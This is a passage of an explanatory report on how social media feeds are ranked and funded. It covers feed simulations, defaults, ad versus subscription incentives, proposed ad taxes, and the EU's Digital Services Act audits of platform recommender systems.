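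| Measure, applied to everyone | Monthly retweets per user | Diversity of attention | Segregation of audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | −1.6 | −0.001 | No clear change |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | No clear change |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |

Diversity is the fraction of accounts that effectively share a user's attention. A user who divides retweets equally among 4 of 80 accounts scores 0.05. With 75 to 90 accounts in the data each month, a gain of 0.012 means about one more account per user. Segregation is higher when accounts fall into groups whose audiences barely overlap. The chronological feed reduced segregation in every simulated run.

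Pisani and colleagues also looked for settings that would improve all three outcomes. Reducing the advantage of frequent posters, while giving more weight to what less similar users retweeted, raised retweets by 3.8 per user. But the improvements in diversity and segregation were only about a tenth of those from the chronological feed.

A simulation like this can help compare interventions that researchers have tested on different platforms with different metrics, and show which ones are worth testing in a real experiment. The model had some success in reproducing past behavior. In 54 of 55 months, it described retweets better than a baseline that repeated the previous month's retweets. Its measure of segregation tracked the real one only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61.

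The model can't show how people would respond to a change that breaks its assumptions. It assumes that each user sees the same number of posts under a chronological feed, but Facebook users given such a feed spent a fifth less time on the site, so the true loss of retweets could be larger. Users in the model never start retweeting a new account, and politicians don't change what they post. The simulated prompts last a full month, although the Facebook trial detected no effect over three weeks.

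The outcomes also don't include accuracy. A user who stops retweeting a hoax site loses both engagement and diversity in this model, so an intervention that worked as intended would look slightly harmful. The chronological feed scores well partly because the comparison doesn't count the extra untrustworthy content that Facebook users saw.

### Defaults, and complying in form

A setting affects only the people who use it, so the default matters. Suppose that turning off autoplay saves each person who does it 21 minutes a day. If 2% of users find the switch, average viewing falls by about 25 seconds a day. If the service turns autoplay off for everyone and half turn it back on, average viewing falls by more than ten minutes a day. The real difference might be smaller, because the few who look for a switch may be those who benefit most, but the default would probably still matter. Few people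 use ranking controls either, as an earlier section described.

The default also matters for audiences as a whole. In the Italian simulation, a chronological feed reduced segregation in 86% of runs when a random tenth of users had it, and in every run when all users had it. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed without profiling, but far fewer people will use it as an option than as the default. The people who choose it also won't be a random tenth of users, since on X they were older and better educated than the rest.

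A company can therefore provide every feature on a regulator's list and lose very little watch time. Netflix has let people turn off autoplay since 2020, but at the time of the experiment they could do so only in a web browser, and 92% of participants watched on a smart TV. TikTok users can dismiss its time manager. A platform could put its chronological feed behind a second tab and return people to the algorithmic feed each time they open the app.

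A company could also make up the lost minutes elsewhere. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, argues that addictive design is a property of the whole service, because infinite scroll and autoplay prolong a visit, notifications start the next one, and data about the user makes both more effective. A company that removed autoplay and sent twice as many notifications might shorten visits without reducing total viewing. A test therefore has to measure total time as well as the length of each visit. It should also record how many people go back to the old setting and how often the app asked them to.

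The X experiment suggests that the default matters most when someone first joins. If the algorithm influences whom people follow, and they keep following those accounts, offering a chronological feed after two years comes too late to undo much of its effect. Gauthier and colleagues studied existing users, so this is still a guess. A platform could test it by randomly assigning new users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for their first few months, then comparing which accounts the two groups follow and what they know about the news.

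## Changing how the platform earns its money

Many of the changes described so far reduce watch time or might do so, and an ad-funded company loses revenue when people watch less. A company that earned its money another way would have less reason to resist these changes. Subscriptions, public funding and taxes on advertising could all change a company's incentives, but they improve the feed only if they lead the staff who set the ranking weights to reward something other than watch time.

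### What an extra minute earns

Let d be the share of users who quit each month, so the average user stays for 1/d months. On an ad-funded service, suppose each user watches m minutes a month and each minute earns a. On a subscription service, suppose each user pays a flat monthly fee, F. Over the whole time it keeps a user, the company earns

a × m / d from advertising, or

F / d from a subscription

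An extra minute of watch time raises the first figure directly. It raises the second only if it makes the user less likely to quit, and it costs the company a little to deliver.

The table compares four feeds using invented numbers. As in the two-video example, each minute of watch time earns the platform a quarter of a cent from ads. The subscription costs $3 a month.

| Feed | Minutes a month | Quit each month | Earned per user from ads | Earned per user from subscription |
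|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1,200 | 5.0% | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| More tempting | 1,320 | 5.4% | $61.11 | $55.56 |
| Better, and people stay longer | 1,320 | 4.5% | $73.33 | $66.67 |
| Useful sooner | 1,080 | 4.8% | $56.25 | $62.50 |

Both companies would do best with the third feed. The source of revenue matters when viewing time and loyalty move in opposite directions. The more tempting feed raises viewing by 10% and quitting by only 8%, so the ad-funded company gains from it, but the subscription company loses money. The last feed helps people find what they want and leave, so the subscription company gains from it and the ad-funded company loses money.

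A subscription gives the company a reason to care only about retention. Retention is a better goal than watch time, but, as the first section explained, it doesn't reward accuracy.

### Why subscription services still pursue viewing hours

Netflix autoplayed the next episode years before it began selling ads in 2022, so it had a reason other than advertising to keep people watching. The likely reason is that viewing hours are an early sign of whether a subscriber will renew. Someone who watched nothing last month is an obvious candidate to cancel, and staff can count hours the same evening, while a cancellation may be months away.

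Hours watched are a reasonable guide for telling people who use the service from people who have forgotten it, but a poor one for choosing between the first two feeds in the table. A subscription company that chose by minutes would pick the tempting feed and lose $4.44 per user. Its staff might not notice for a year, because viewing rises immediately while the extra cancellations come slowly.

Many subscription services now also sell ads. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, cite figures showing that at streaming services offering plans with and without ads, 46% of subscriptions in 2025 included ads. They add that a plan with ads can bring in as much revenue per user as one without, or more.

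A company with both sources of revenue falls between the two in the table. If ads supply a share s of its revenue, a 10% rise in viewing raises its monthly revenue by s × 10%, and it gains overall only if quitting rises by a smaller percentage. With half its revenue from ads, it would accept up to 5% more quitting. It would therefore reject the tempting feed. It would also reject the feed that is useful sooner, because losing 5% of monthly revenue outweighs a 4% fall in quitting.

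### A model in which ads mislead some people

The formulas leave out how ads affect the people who watch them. Acemoglu and colleagues modeled this mathematically, with a firm that sells one product, a platform that shows ads for it, and users, only some of whom the product suits. Users who see the ad form a good or bad impression of the product. Good impressions are more common among users it suits, so the ads carry real information. But a well-targeted ad can also make an unsuitable product look appealing. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, and naive users underestimate it.

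After a good impression, a user's belief that the product is suitable should be

φ₁q / (φ₁q + φ₀(1 − q))

Here q is the chance that it suits the user, φ₁ is the chance of a good impression if it does, and φ₀ is the chance of a good impression if it doesn't. Naive users do the same sum with too low a value for φ₀. In one of the paper's examples, q is 0.5, φ₁ is 0.7 and φ₀ is 0.3, but naive users think φ₀ is zero. The formula then gives these beliefs:

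| Belief that the product is suitable | Sophisticated users | Naive users |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ad | 50% | 50% |
| After a good impression | 70% | 100% |
| After a bad impression | 30% | 23% |
| Average after the ad | 50% | 62% |

Half of each group gets a good impression. Among sophisticated users, the good and bad impressions cancel out, so on average they buy no more than before. They buy more wisely, but the firm gains nothing from this and won't pay for it. Naive users buy more on average, so all the platform's ad revenue comes from them.

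Suppose first that the platform has to choose between ads and a subscription. If ads often make unsuitable products look good, it chooses ads and shows so many that naive users are barely willing to stay and sophisticated users leave. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Naive users buy things that don't suit them, and their extra demand leads the firm selling the products to raise its price, which sophisticated users also have to pay.

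The subscription doesn't make users better off either. In the model, the platform charges a fee equal to the full value users get from the entertainment, so they end up as well off as they would have been without it. Subscriptions are the better option because they don't leave users worse off.

In the model, offering a choice between a plan with ads and a paid plan without them makes matters worse. A platform limited to one plan loses sophisticated users' subscription fees if it targets naive users with ads, so it sometimes earns more by offering everyone a subscription. A platform with two plans can collect those fees and still show ads to naive users, so it advertises heavily in some cases where it would otherwise run no ads.

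Competition doesn't solve the problem. Two firms with identical products would normally undercut each other until their prices fell to cost, but ads persuade different people to prefer different products, so both firms can charge more than cost. Competing platforms show fewer ads than a monopoly would, but they still target naive users.

Taxing advertising can help users. In the model, it would be best for everyone to see some ads and for naive users to see fewer than others, but naive users would choose the plan with more ads if given a choice. The best available policy is therefore to show everyone the same moderate level of advertising. This would require a tax on ads above that level and subsidies to both the platform and the firm. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a flat tax on ad revenue also makes users better off if the rate is high enough.

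The rate matters because a flat tax works by making the platform change its business. Suppose ads earn $3 per user, and a subscription would earn $2 per current user after accounting for those who would leave. A 20% tax would reduce ad earnings to $2.40 per user, so the platform would keep running ads. A 50% tax would reduce them to $1.50, so it would switch to subscriptions. The paper doesn't estimate what rate a real company would need.

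The model concerns beliefs about products, not news. It takes the content and the time people spend as given, so there is no feed to rank. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that ad funding may encourage more addictive or emotionally provocative content, but leave this to future work. They assume that some users are naive without measuring how many. In an extension, naive users learn from bad purchases, which makes heavy advertising less profitable, but the main results still hold if new users keep arriving quickly.

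### An experiment on how much people mind ads

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favorable view of advertising in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, a University of Warwick working paper. They treated the attention that ads take up as the price of using social media, and measured how people responded to seeing fewer ads.

The researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who mainly used the site in Chrome on a computer. A browser extension recorded six weeks of normal use and then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. It hid most ads for one group. For another, it replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people, which kept the number of ads about the same but removed most of the targeting. Each of these groups had its own control group. For the ad-replacement control group, the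 extension went through the same steps but replaced each ad with itself, so that any delay or glitch would affect both groups. The main test lasted six weeks, and the extension kept running until about nineteen weeks after the change began.

| Effect on | Most ads hidden | Ads meant for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook, first six weeks | +6% (not significant) | No significant change |
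| Posts and comments seen, first six weeks | +9% (not significant at 5%) | No significant change |
| Time on Facebook, all nineteen weeks | +0.6 minutes a day | −1.7 minutes a day (−13%) |
| Payment wanted to give up Facebook for four weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

Hiding ads cut their share of what people saw by 82% but increased time on the site by only about 6%. On these figures, a 10% cut in advertising would increase use by roughly 0.7%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a nine-year experiment that found a similarly weak response when Facebook removed ads, including on phones, for a random 0.5% of its users. People also used Facebook less in the long run when their ads were badly targeted, which suggests that they benefit from well-chosen ads.

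The estimated effects on total use are no longer statistically significant under a more cautious method of calculating random error, except in versions of the analysis that reduce the influence of extremely heavy users. The estimates of what people would want to be paid are also imprecise. But the nine-year experiment makes it unlikely that most people would use Facebook much more without ads.

Facebook shows some people more ads than others. Ads made up about 13% of the average feed, but two-thirds of the daily variation in that share came from lasting differences between people. The share was nearly two percentage points lower for users who the researchers predicted would be more sensitive to ads. Facebook therefore shows the most ads to the people who mind them least, as a company maximizing profit would. Acemoglu and colleagues would also expect this pattern if the people who mind ads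 least are the naive ones.

### What would happen if Facebook charged

The researchers used their results to simulate a Facebook with no ads and a single monthly fee. Profits were slightly lower than with ads, though the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion, and users were worse off. The platform earned more from each person who stayed, but the fee drove many people away, and a social network is worth less to the remaining users when their friends leave.

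However, nobody in the experiment paid a fee. The researchers asked people how much money they would want to give up Facebook for four weeks, and assumed they would pay 5% of that amount to keep it. They took this figure from earlier research on the gap between what people want for giving something up and what they would pay to keep it. On that assumption, someone who wanted $100 to leave would pay at most $5 to stay. If the right figure were 10%, people would pay about twice as much, and subscriptions could easily become the more profitable choice.

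The finding that users are better off with ads depends less on the 5% figure. If people barely notice when most ads are removed, removing the ads benefits them very little, and any substantial fee will outweigh that benefit.

The simulation also covered a mixed arrangement like Meta's in Europe, where people can pay to avoid ads or use the service with them. About 17% chose to pay, and profits, time spent and the benefit to users hardly changed.

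### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams could be right about what they studied, because they count different things as harm.

| | Acemoglu and colleagues | Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost of ads to users | Bad purchases and higher prices | Time and attention |
| How they value the outcome | By how well the product turns out to suit the buyer | By what users say the service is worth to them |
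| Prices of advertised products | Rise for everyone | Not included |
| Reaction to more or fewer ads | Derived from assumptions | Measured |
| Content of the feed | Fixed | Fixed |

A naive user might buy a useless kitchen gadget every month because of an ad. This person likes the ads, doesn't mind seeing more, and uses Facebook less when the ads become irrelevant. In the Warwick experiment, the user would look like someone who benefits from advertising. Tolerance of ads is consistent with ads being harmless, but the model also predicts it in people the ads mislead.

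The experiment also couldn't detect advertising's effect on prices. Manufacturers don't change their prices when researchers hide ads from a few hundred people, so even a large price increase caused by advertising as a whole would affect the treated and control groups equally.

Acemoglu and colleagues model what happens if enough people are naive, but they don't show that enough people are. They cite the same nine-year Facebook experiment and accept that the direct annoyance of ads may be small. Researchers could test the rest of their argument by recording what people buy with and without ads, and asking them a month later whether they would buy it again.

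Neither study shows whether a subscription would improve the feed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say their conclusion holds the quality of content constant, and they cite their own earlier research on how pursuing engagement can lead platforms to favor toxic posts. If a fee led Facebook to rank by something better than engagement, users would gain a benefit that the simulation leaves out. That benefit would have to be large to make up for the fee. Someone who gets $5 of value a month from the free version and would have to pay $3 for the paid one would need it to be worth $8 to be equally well off.

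### A tax on digital advertising

In their 2024 essay *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson propose a flat 50% tax on a company's digital ad revenue above $500 million a year, applied first to revenue earned in the United States. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can move profits to low-tax countries. They would not tax subscription income.

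The essay cites an estimate that TikTok's US ad revenue was then close to $10 billion a year. At that level, the company would owe half of $9.5 billion, or $4.75 billion. A company with $600 million in ad revenue would owe $50 million, or 8% of its total, but would keep only half of each additional dollar.

The economist Paul Romer had earlier proposed a tax that starts at $5 billion and rises in steps, to give the largest companies a reason to split up. Acemoglu and Johnson object that three smaller companies with Meta's business model would do the same damage as one large one. They want to make ad-funded companies of every size look for other revenue because, they argue, ads reward a platform for keeping people engaged with hate speech, sensational news and anything else that provokes outrage or envy. Their essay addresses the effect on content that the mathematical model leaves out, but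 it relies on examples and earlier research and does not measure how a tax would change a feed.

The tax would do little to change how a company that stayed with ads ranks its feed. In the formula a × m / d, halving a halves the revenue from every feed, so the more tempting feed still earns more than the current one, and the company has the same reason to maximize minutes. For a company with some subscription income, the tax would increase the share of revenue that comes from subscriptions. A company that now earns half its revenue from each source would get a third of its after-tax revenue from ads. It would then accept at most 3.3% more quitting for a 10% rise in viewing, instead of 5%.

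A low rate would therefore probably raise money without changing many feeds. Austria introduced a tax on online advertising in 2020 at 5%, a tenth of the rate Acemoglu and Johnson want. But the Warwick simulation suggests subscriptions could earn Facebook nearly as much as ads. If so, even a modest tax might lead the company to switch to subscriptions. Its users would then be worse off by the simulation's measure, unless the feed improved a great deal.

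A platform would probably pass on some of the cost of a tax on ad revenue. Advertisers might pay higher prices. If the platform switched to subscriptions, users would pay fees, and those who couldn't afford them would lose the service. The tax would also depend on how much ad revenue a site earned, not on its accuracy, so a careful news site could owe it while a subscription-funded site that promotes conspiracy theories owed nothing.

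### Ad-free plans from YouTube and Meta

YouTube has the most successful subscription business of the large ad-funded platforms. In 2025, YouTube earned more than $60 billion from ads and subscriptions (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*), including about $20 billion from subscriptions (Music Business Worldwide, *YouTube's subscription business is now generating roughly $20bn a year*). Its Music and Premium plans had 100 million subscribers in February 2024 and 125 million in March 2025. They had passed 150 million by October 2026 (Keys, 2026, *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3*). The subscriber counts, except perhaps the first, include free trials, and some subscribers pay only for music.

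More than two billion people use YouTube each month, and well under a tenth of them pay to avoid its ads. Subscriptions are not replacing advertising. YouTube's ad revenue grew by 11% in the first quarter of 2026, to $9.88 billion, though subscription revenue grew faster (Music Business Worldwide, *In Q1, YouTube Music and Premium saw ‘largest quarterly increase’*, 2026). Ad revenue rose by 9% in the third quarter (Cobb, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026).

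If a third of YouTube's revenue comes from subscriptions, the earlier rule suggests that the company should accept up to 6.7% more quitting for a 10% rise in viewing, instead of 10%. But this figure averages over subscribers and free users. Nearly everything YouTube earns from a free user still comes from ads, so its incentive to keep that person watching is unchanged, except that a better experience might persuade them to subscribe.

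Removing the ads from someone's feed doesn't change how the software ranks the videos. A company could rank subscribers' videos only for their satisfaction, since it no longer earns more when they watch more. This would require a second set of weights, and probably separate tests to choose them. If the company uses one formula for everybody, free users will dominate both the data used to train the models and the experiments used to judge each change, so subscribers will get a feed designed to sell ads even though they don't see any. Creators would also have little reason to change what they make if the company divided the subscription money among them by minutes watched.

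YouTube could show that subscriptions had changed its objective by publishing the ranking weights it uses for subscribers and for other viewers, or by reporting a ranking change that it made for subscribers even though the change reduced their viewing. Its revenue figures can't show whether the objective changed.

Meta would have a bigger change to make, since advertising still brings in over 97% of its revenue, according to a company filing cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. In their simulation of Meta's European offer, 17% of users took it up. That prediction is based on American computer users, so the share of Europeans who pay could be very different.

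People who keep the free version still give the platform their attention and data in exchange. *If “free” means free of data (C-643/25)* (Schrepel, 2026) describes a German case about Facebook's sign-up claim that it "is and remains free". On November 19, 2026, an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that a service is not free if people provide personal data in exchange for it. The court doesn't have to follow this advice.

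Paid plans may also put some users at a disadvantage. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the platform concentrates ads, and the people they mislead, on the free plan. Real people also choose free plans for other reasons, mainly because they can't afford a paid one. If a company improved its ranking only for subscribers, poorer users would keep the feed that rewards watch time.

### Recommendations from public broadcasters

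A public broadcaster earns nothing directly from an extra minute of viewing. In Britain, for example, households pay for the BBC through a licence fee that is the same however much they watch. But they have to pay it even if they prefer to watch something else.

A publicly funded broadcaster does not earn its money by the minute watched, but it will struggle to keep political support for its budget if few people watch. Its managers therefore still have a reason to count viewers, but less reason to maximize total hours. If 100 people watch for ten hours each, the total is the same as if 500 people watch for two hours each, but the larger audience is much easier to defend to the public that pays. A recommender designed to reach more people could reward the number who see something worthwhile, or the share who watch any news at all.

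The broadcaster also has an easier job than YouTube. Its editors have already chosen the programs, so the software can focus on matching them to viewers without having to judge the claims in billions of uploads. The approach therefore doesn't transfer well to a platform where anyone can post. A government that paid for the ranking of everyone's posts would also be tempted to influence the ranking, which is more dangerous than influence over one broadcaster among many.

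Public funding makes a better objective possible but doesn't guarantee one. If a public broadcaster copied a commercial system and trained it to predict viewing time, its feed would still favor whatever keeps people watching, even without ads. To judge whether a broadcaster had done better, evaluators would need to know what its software predicts and test what its viewers learn, as they would with a private company.

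### Letting someone else supply the ranking

A platform could also keep its business model and let other organizations rank posts. Bluesky already allows this, as in the election experiment described earlier. A university, a newspaper or a public broadcaster could offer a feed that ranks posts by accuracy or users' survey answers, while the network keeps its own feed.

Letting outside providers write the ranking formula can change its objective more completely than the other options can. It also keeps one company from deciding for everyone what is worth seeing. But users can choose a feed that flatters their politics, and a provider that sells ads would still have a reason to keep people watching.

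Someone has to pay for the computing needed to score posts for quality. If a network carries five million posts a day and a provider uses a language model to score each one at a hundredth of a cent, the scoring costs $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year. A feed with a million users could cover this with about 18 cents a year from each, but one with 10,000 users would need about $18 from each. Small providers would therefore need grants or cheaper methods, such as scoring only posts from selected accounts.

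Facebook, TikTok and YouTube have much less reason than a small network to let other organizations provide feeds. If an outside provider's feed satisfied people in half the time, the platform would show half as many ads while still paying to store and deliver the videos. It could charge the provider for access, but the provider would then need enough revenue to replace the lost ad income, and would probably have to charge users.

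Even on an open network, most people may never pick another feed. If the share who did were similar to the 1% or 2% who use existing controls, the network's default feed would still determine what 98% or more of its users saw.

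## Auditing what a feed rewards

A platform holds nearly all the evidence about what its feed rewards. If it says it ranks videos by what viewers value, viewers have little way to check. Since 2023, the EU has required the largest platforms to hire independent auditors to check their compliance with EU rules, including some about feeds. These audits now provide a record of what professional auditors do and don't examine.

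### What an auditor has to find out

Auditors should start with the company's stated objective, which has to be clear enough to test. "Long-term satisfaction" could mean survey answers, return visits or both, so the company has to say how it measures satisfaction and over what period. The auditors then need the weights in the ranking formula, including any set for particular ages or regions.

Weights go out of date quickly. According to Moehring and colleagues, a platform may run thousands of experiments a year and make dozens or hundreds of changes to its recommendations. Which changes survive depends on how the company judges its product teams. Many technology companies give each team a goal and a few numbers to hit, and some tie pay to those numbers. If the formula gives survey answers a large weight but the company judges the ranking team by minutes watched per quarter, the team will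 keep whatever changes raise minutes watched. After a hundred such changes, the feed may favor long viewing even though nobody has changed the survey weight.

Auditors also need evidence of how the feed affects users over a year or more, because a company can have sensible weights and goals and still be wrong about their effect.

Public disclosures cover little of this. Moehring and colleagues reviewed the explanations that platforms publish about their feeds under EU law. By early 2025, only TikTok and Snap had said anything about which signals count most, and both put engagement first. No platform disclosed how it judged the teams that work on ranking.

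### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | What the company intended | Whether the live feed works that way |
| Code and weights | How the software combines its predictions | Whether users are better off |
| Test accounts | How the feed responds to particular behavior | What real people think of the result |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw and how they rated it | Why the software chose it |
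| The company's own experiments | What a change did to users over months | Anything the company didn't measure |

Professional auditors rely mainly on documents, interviews and samples of code. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026), a study of four of the EU's first audit reports, traces these methods to financial auditing. These methods suit accounting controls, which change slowly. But a feed keeps learning from new behavior, so the findings of a single check may soon be out of date.

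Test accounts let researchers observe a feed for much longer. Researchers create accounts with chosen ages, locations and interests, have software or people operate them, and record what the platform recommends. To test whether a feed responds to users' stated preferences, they could have two sets of accounts watch the same videos for the same number of minutes, while only one set presses "not interested" on every video about celebrities. If both sets keep getting the same number of celebrity videos, the button has very little effect.

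Auditors can also use such accounts to catch a platform giving false explanations for its recommendations. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have misunderstood how the feed worked.

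Solarova and colleagues want auditors to use test accounts much more, but concede that the accounts are hard to build, behave unlike real people and often produce results that other researchers can't replicate. In their example, accounts posing as teenagers and as young adults would use a platform for 20 days. If the teenagers' accounts didn't get significantly fewer ads matching their interests than the young adults' accounts did, the auditors would conclude that the platform was profiling minors. But small tests often miss real differences, so the less data the auditors collected, the more likely they would be to reach that conclusion. They would do better to compare teenage accounts that had watched fitness videos with teenage accounts that hadn't, and check whether the first group got more fitness ads.

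A test account can show what a feed responds to, but it has no considered judgment, so it can't show whether the recommendations were worth a user's time. To measure that, researchers need data donated by real users, as in the Twitter audit. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their recordings don't reveal the ranking formula.

Only experiments can show how the feed affects people over a year, and outsiders mostly depend on the company for them. An auditor therefore needs several kinds of evidence, partly to check each for errors against the others.

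### How the EU's audits work

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify, and in August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The company behind each designated service must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, and it chooses and pays the auditor itself.

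For each legal duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Auditors can also decline to reach a conclusion. Most also give an overall opinion. Any opinion that is negative or positive with comments must include recommendations, and the company then publishes a report on what it has done about them.

Several of these duties concern feeds. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender system and why some matter more than others. Article 38 requires it to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require it to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate, including those from its recommender system.

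None of these articles requires a feed to reward accuracy or users' judgment. A company that ranked only by watch time and explained this clearly could get a positive audit opinion on Article 27.

### What the first auditors left out

The first audit reports, published in late 2024, covered 19 services. Holznagel read most of them for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found large gaps. EY, which audited Facebook, gave no conclusion on fourteen provisions, including the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating the company. KPMG did the same for TikTok on six provisions.

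The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. The fear is understandable, but Holznagel points out that the law contains no exemption for duties under investigation, and EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor could give an opinion on the available evidence and warn that the Commission might know more. Auditors now scrutinize a company least where regulators already suspect a problem.

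In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its feed could lead people into "rabbit holes" of harmful content, according to Telecompaper's *EU says TikTok feeds failing to protect users' mental health*. Two years earlier, KPMG had given no conclusion on some duties, including the duty to assess this kind of risk.

When auditors did reach conclusions, they often used the company's own definitions. EY's contract with Meta said EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how platforms defined "directly and easily accessible", the standard for the setting that lets users change their feed. Pinterest's definition involved a pop-up and a single click. Snap's required only that the tools be available to all users. TikTok redacted its definition from the published report.

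Whether a platform passes depends on these definitions. Campaigners had complained that when people chose a feed without profiling, Facebook and Instagram didn't keep them on it. Holznagel notes that EY didn't mention this as a problem, presumably because EY had never said that the choice needed to last.

In its YouTube report, EY also gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation, and found that the main parameters matched the ones YouTube had published. This makes it less likely that YouTube lied about the inputs. But YouTube lists both watch time and survey answers among its signals, and confirming that both are present doesn't show how much each one affects the ranking.

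Auditors also checked the same duty in very different ways. On whether users could really change their recommendations, Solarova and colleagues found that:

- YouTube's auditors compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings, and were satisfied.
- Facebook's and Instagram's auditors checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach, and were satisfied. The two reports were nearly identical.
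- TikTok's auditors said that they couldn't get enough evidence of how the settings had worked over the whole year, and gave a negative conclusion.

TikTok may have received the worst audit results because its auditors used the most demanding test. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four reports from three companies, and Solarova and colleagues couldn't see the confidential versions, which may describe more testing. A reader who compared only the auditors' opinions would conclude that TikTok's controls were worse than Instagram's, but the reports don't support that.

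### X and its two auditors

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on duties under investigation, although the industry's practice was not to. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. Albert reports that FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender system, its advertising and its use of data. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but never produced the assessment.

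FTI's audit was tougher than the others, but it didn't test what the feed rewarded. Chapman reports that FTI had planned to test X's recommender system directly but lacked the resources. FTI's criticisms were about X's failure to study its own feed.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission was investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then hired another auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO, like EY, KPMG and Deloitte, belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on matters the Commission is investigating, and BDO followed that advice. Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU rules on other kinds of audit require it. But because X could choose a replacement whose approach was already public, it did not have to answer FTI's criticism.

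### Better scores in the second round

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from late 2025. KPMG was again TikTok's auditor, so it was partly assessing its own profession's work.

| Opinions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

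The columns add up to 100%, so they leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The negative share can therefore fall even if no company has changed anything. If auditors give 100 opinions, 11 of them negative, and the next year decline to conclude on five of those 11, the negative share falls from 11% to about 6% (6 out of 95). X previously had a critical auditor and later had no negative opinions on individual duties.

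Some of the improvement is probably real. For example, negative opinions on public databases of ads fell from about 63% to 19%, and KPMG describes specific faults that companies had fixed. But KPMG's figures can't show how much of the overall change came from better conduct, and four of the 23 services were in their first year.

The overall opinions are even harder to interpret, and they shouldn't be read as a ranking of how well the services treat their users. Nineteen of the 23 services got a negative one, and the only fully positive report went to Stripchat, a pornography site. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, while EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in the first round to the largest share of any service in the second, although its auditor gave one opinion per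 article and KPMG counted it for every duty in that article.

Platforms did especially well on the recommender rules. Between 13% and 25% of audit opinions were negative in the first round, depending on the rule, and none were in the second. Yet KPMG says that many platforms still give too little detail about how they weight and prioritize their parameters, which is the information an outsider would most need. The auditors treated this as grounds for a comment rather than a negative opinion. On the broader duty to reduce systemic risks, only 30% of opinions were positive without comments, and 17% of auditors reached no conclusion.

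Professional auditors can judge a design when they choose to. One auditor gave its client a negative opinion on manipulative design because the client used infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

Some third-round reports were still missing on December 1, 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Among those already published, FTI again found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors and rejected the company's argument that age checks would push people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir warn that the reports measure companies against the risks the law describes and don't show whether users are safe.

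### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers two ways to get the data they would need to examine what hired auditors leave out. Platforms must let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data, such as public posts, to study systemic risks. Since October 29, 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request data that isn't public, under rules on how companies must handle requests and keep the data secure.

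This second route could be more useful here, because survey answers and ranking scores are never public. But the research has to concern systemic risks, so someone studying whether a feed wastes people's time would probably have to connect that question to a risk the law names, such as harm to minors' well-being.

There is little evidence yet on how well the system works. In the second round, auditors gave no negative opinions on Article 40, but KPMG notes that no researcher had requested data from the platforms during the audit period. The auditors had approved policies and internal instructions that nobody had used. They treated the main provisions as not yet applicable for about half the services.

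Moehring and colleagues note that some public data has become harder to get since Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, and X raised the price of its data. They want platforms to continuously publish three samples: the most widely shown public posts, the posts with the most engagement, and what a typical user sees in one visit. The last would let anyone check how much of an ordinary visit is, say, news or copied videos. Lists of top posts can't show this because they leave out most of what people see.

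### What Better Feeds proposes

The most developed plan for making feeds transparent is by Moehring and colleagues, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in 2025. It would have a platform disclose the data and weights used in its ranking, how it measures long-term value to users, and the metrics it uses to judge its ranking teams.

The disclosure of which metrics a platform uses to judge its teams may be the most revealing. A platform tracks hundreds or thousands of metrics, and outsiders would learn little about which ones matter if it published them all. The few it uses to judge a team's success show what the company is trying to achieve. A company could publish a more flattering list than the one its staff use, so Moehring and colleagues want independent auditors to check the published list.

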